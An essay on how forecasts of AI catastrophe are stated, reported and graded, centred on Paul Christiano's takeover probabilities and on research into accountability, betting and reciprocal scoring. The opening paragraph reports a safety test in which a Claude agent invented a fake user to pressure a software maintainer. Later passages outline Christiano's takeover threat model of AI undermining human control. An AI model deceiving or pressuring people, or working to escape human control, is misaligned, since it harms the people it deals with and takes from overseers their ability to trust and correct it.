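In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quoted the remark and part of his argument: developers train AI systems to score well, which isn't the same as wanting to help people, and in a British safety test a Claude agent had invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer.

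The remark as Field printed it has a deadline but no numerical probability, and it fails the first check because it doesn't define a takeover. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, also left out a definition and paraphrased the remark as suggesting that AI may *try* to take over, which is much more likely than AI succeeding.

These reports left out part of what the audience heard. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano then immediately defined a takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American army. Two strangers could apply this definition to most cases. It doesn't require anyone to die, although he thought it reasonably likely that many people would. He found it hard to say how high the risk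 was, but compared it to a coin flip if developers go as fast as possible.

Christiano (2026) had published a fuller argument two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argued that once AI can do AI research by itself, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. He expected this to produce superintelligence, trained by methods that could lead it to undermine human control, and he gave his probabilities in a footnote. A week after the lecture, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked him for a figure.

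| 2026 | Period | Condition | Christiano's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, written statement | One year | None | 4% |
| September, written statement | Three years | None | 15% |
| November, lecture | Three years | Developers go as fast as they can | About a coin flip |
| November, interview | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November, interview | One year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

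The two September figures are consistent. A risk of 4% in the first year and 15% over three years implies an average of about 6% a year in the second and third, which agrees with his comment in the lecture that much of the risk is further out.

It is harder to tell whether he became more worried between September and November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several things had changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. He may have raised his estimate a lot, since the headline figure is two and a half times the 4% in his footnote. But 4% is four times 1%, so someone who thinks in ratios could describe 4% as more like 10% than 1%, and his estimate may have hardly changed.

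His treatment of evidence is also incomplete. Gibbs quotes him as saying that recent events are roughly what we might expect to see shortly before something really bad. This is only half of a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out how likely those events were if nothing bad is coming. He has also given dated estimates but has no log of them. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, so a reader can't compare it with the 15%.

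His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow comes closest to a resolvable forecast. Someone could score it in November 2027, provided people agree by then on what superintelligence is and whether development slowed.

Speakers shouldn't be expected to recite conditional probabilities in a lecture, but they can state an event, a deadline and a number in one sentence and then tell people where to find the reasons. Christiano gave the event and the deadline but left out the unconditional number, which he had already published and could have repeated or revised. That was a small fault, and the reports that dropped his definition did more damage. His written argument still lacks probabilities for its steps, a range and any advance statement of what would change his mind. He openly describes the figures as subjective beliefs that don't come from a model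 capable of precise or stable estimates.

### What accountability does to judgement

Having to justify oneself can reduce biases, make no difference or make them worse, according to Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that it helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

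Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, explain why these conditions matter. People who know their audience's views and haven't yet committed to a position tend to agree with the audience because that is easiest. People who don't know those views are more likely to look for faults in their own reasoning before anyone else does. Those who have already taken a position mostly look for ways to defend it.

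Nora faces these pressures too. If most of her readers are worried about AI, she will feel some pressure to give a higher number, and once she has published 6% she will feel some pressure to defend it. Audiences can influence professionals as well as students in laboratories. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and being accountable could lead them to stress what their key colleagues would accept over what was most accurate. Nora's promise to say 11% or 3.9% partly protects her, because changing her number would then mean keeping her word.

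Forecasters can be judged by how they reached an answer (process accountability) or by whether the answer was right (outcome accountability). Most laboratory studies support judging the process. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that people who expected to explain their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less inclined to put more money into a failing project.

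But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. The experimenters seldom told people which methods they would approve of, so people had to think broadly to be safe. Employees who are given an official procedure may just follow it. The experimenters may also have shown more respect to the people they judged on process by offering them an interview, while many of the others only got a bonus for being right.

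A much longer experiment favoured judging people on outcomes. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. About 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to be judged on accuracy, on process or on an equal mix of the two. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often, and half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of people's written reasons.

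The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on a Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, double the range used so far. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, so judging people on accuracy made them somewhat more accurate. A group that nobody judged did worst, at 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it separately, and its members may already have been weaker forecasters. The one clear advantage of process accountability was that it produced explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

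That advantage matters for catastrophe estimates, where readers have little except the explanation. Ezra Karger similarly says in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that officials find it hard to act on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet, and easier to rely on an analyst who can tell them which mechanisms matter. Nora can therefore let readers judge her two dozen short forecasts on accuracy alone, and her 6% on her reasoning. Authors may learn to satisfy a checklist like the one above by rote, but a checker can guard against that by disputing one step in detail instead of ticking all seven boxes.

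### What an author can stake

Nora can bet on the incident, though she can't bet on the catastrophe in the ordinary way. She gives the incident a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, so they might settle on odds that imply 20%. She pays the sceptic $20 if 2028 ends without an incident, and the sceptic pays her $80 if one happens. By her figures she expects to gain 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = $10, and the sceptic expects to gain the same amount by his or her own figures. Both therefore have a reason to bet, and either could lose money by bluffing.

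For the end of the world, the person who expects it has to be paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of doom is p and

100 = (1 − p) × 200

which gives 50%. If he could invest the $100 at 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the break-even probability would fall to about 35%.

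Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet suggests that he put the chance of doom by 2030 at more than about a third, but only if he didn't simply want a loan. Repaying double the $100 after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Credit cards charge more than that, so someone short of cash might accept Caplan's terms without fearing AI at all. The sum is also too small for losing it to matter much to either man.

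The method works better for high probabilities and short deadlines. Someone who gives a takeover a 10% chance within a year should be willing to take $100 now and repay up to $111, before interest, if it doesn't happen. Someone who gives it a 1% chance should agree to repay at most $101. With interest at 2%, Nora should agree to repay up to $171 at the end of 2050, and a person who thinks the risk is 0.1% should agree to $161. Over 24 years, the chance that either party to the bet dies, goes bankrupt or forgets matters more than that $10 difference.

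Reciprocal scoring removes the need to wait for the outcome. Forecasters earn money for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, who are trying to predict theirs. If neither group knows what the other will say, the best guess is often the answer that careful reasoning would produce. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers, and people paid this way forecast about as accurately as people paid for being right. In a second test, two groups of skilled forecasters gave similar estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

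Those results are encouraging, though the agreement in the second test shows only that the groups reasoned alike, possibly with the same mistake. The method is weakest when someone knows better than the crowd. Suppose Nora thinks the probability is 6% and is sure that the other group will say 2%. Under a squared penalty, she loses (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016 if she reports 6% and nothing if she reports 2%. If everyone with unusual evidence makes the same calculation, the group's answer stays at 2% however much its members learn.

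This is a serious defect when the question is AI catastrophe, because whole groups have disagreed about it for years. Organisers can limit it by asking forecasters for both their own belief and a prediction of the other group's median, and paying only for the prediction. Forecasters then have no financial reason to misstate their own belief, or to work hard on it. Nora might use the method to make one more short-term forecast, predicting how the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel will next answer a question about catastrophe.

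### Who does the grading

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, point out that graders can differ in whether an analyst knows their opinions beforehand and in how collaborative, hostile or intolerant of dissent they seem to the analyst. A forecaster who wants honest criticism has to think about what the graders are like as carefully as about the forecasts.

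Authors know their own work best, and the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* shows that they can be frank about it. But they also choose which predictions to count and how to average them, and that choice moved the project's result from 58% to 84%. A rival would be tempted to choose rules that make the forecast look worse. Nora could ask one sceptic and one person more worried than she is to agree on the scoring rules now and apply them together in 2028. If they disagree about an outcome, she should publish both judgements.

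Outsiders have begun to keep records of other people's AI forecasts. The website AI Forecast Ledger keeps a numbered list of claims, and the site's *The Wire* (2026) links each day's news to the claims it bears on, with a quotation and an archived copy of the source. These are good habits, but the records have some flaws. In November 2026 the site linked the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a claim about an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, although an event in 2026 can't show whether a forecast for 2025 came true. Also, only some of its archive links give the exact time of the copy, so a reader who follows the others may not see the version the site quoted.

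Before relying on any ledger's verdicts, a reader should know who runs it, who pays for it and whether those people have money or a reputation riding on the answers. A reader who can't establish this about AI Forecast Ledger should give its verdicts no weight. Its archived quotations are still useful, because anyone can compare them with the originals. The claims it cites in late November are also about what AI can do, such as writing most code or passing every test, so even grading them perfectly would reveal little about the later steps of an argument like Nora's.

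### Does openness get punished?

Someone who publishes four conditional probabilities gives critics four numbers to attack, and could have avoided this by just calling the risk "pretty high." If the checks in this section mainly embarrass people who disclose their reasoning, fewer people will disclose it.

Counting misses penalizes people for stating probabilities. Suppose Nora gives 12 of her short forecasts a 25% chance and the other 12 a 75% chance. If she is perfectly calibrated, three of the first dozen will happen and three of the second dozen won't. A hostile journalist can report six failed predictions, while a vague speaker will have none. Yet her average Brier score would be 0.1875, better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. Here the penalty comes from bad grading, and a checker can avoid it by averaging the scores of all her forecasts.

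News coverage is harder to fix. Christiano gave more detail than most people who warn about AI, but Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved*, called his lecture "bizarre". Wilkins opens by saying that a coin toss may be the *best* odds of averting a takeover over the next year or so. As Wells reports it, Christiano's 50% figure was for three years and assumed the fastest possible development, so it was closer to his worst case. Sympathetic writers simplify too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the same figure as a 50% chance that things end disastrously and gives no deadline.

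Yet Wilkins objected mainly to Christiano sitting on the board of a company whose products he fears, and would probably have objected even if Christiano had given no numbers. Being vague doesn't always prevent criticism either, since Forlini criticized Jacob Coxon. A handful of articles isn't enough to tell whether disclosure attracts more criticism overall, but it does seem to change the kind, since people attacked Christiano's figures and position, and Coxon's lack of detail.

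The simplest remedy is to record a missing item as a failure instead of a blank. Under this rule, the table at the start of this section shows a flaw in Nora's definition and an assumption missing from her range, while Sundar Pichai's "pretty high" fails every check that applies to it. The same rule should apply to sceptics. Yann LeCun's comparison with a nuclear holocaust has no number or date, so it is no easier to test than Pichai's remark.

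Some people propose assigning a default forecast to speakers who don't state a probability, so that graders can score them alongside everyone else. A default of 50% is far too harsh for rare events. The median of an expert panel is fairer, but it would give a good score to people who had done no work, and might encourage them to stay silent. It seems better to use the median as a reference point. Karger argues that officials in hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, without saying how large they think it is. Once a figure is published, an interviewer can ask whether a speaker's own estimate is higher or lower, and why.

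A checker can also send the speaker a planned interpretation, such as recording "high risk" as "at least 10% by November 2029", and offer to print any correction beside it. A reply gives the checker a better estimate. A speaker who doesn't reply has little reason to complain about the figure later, but the checker must still label it as an interpretation because the speaker hasn't agreed to it.
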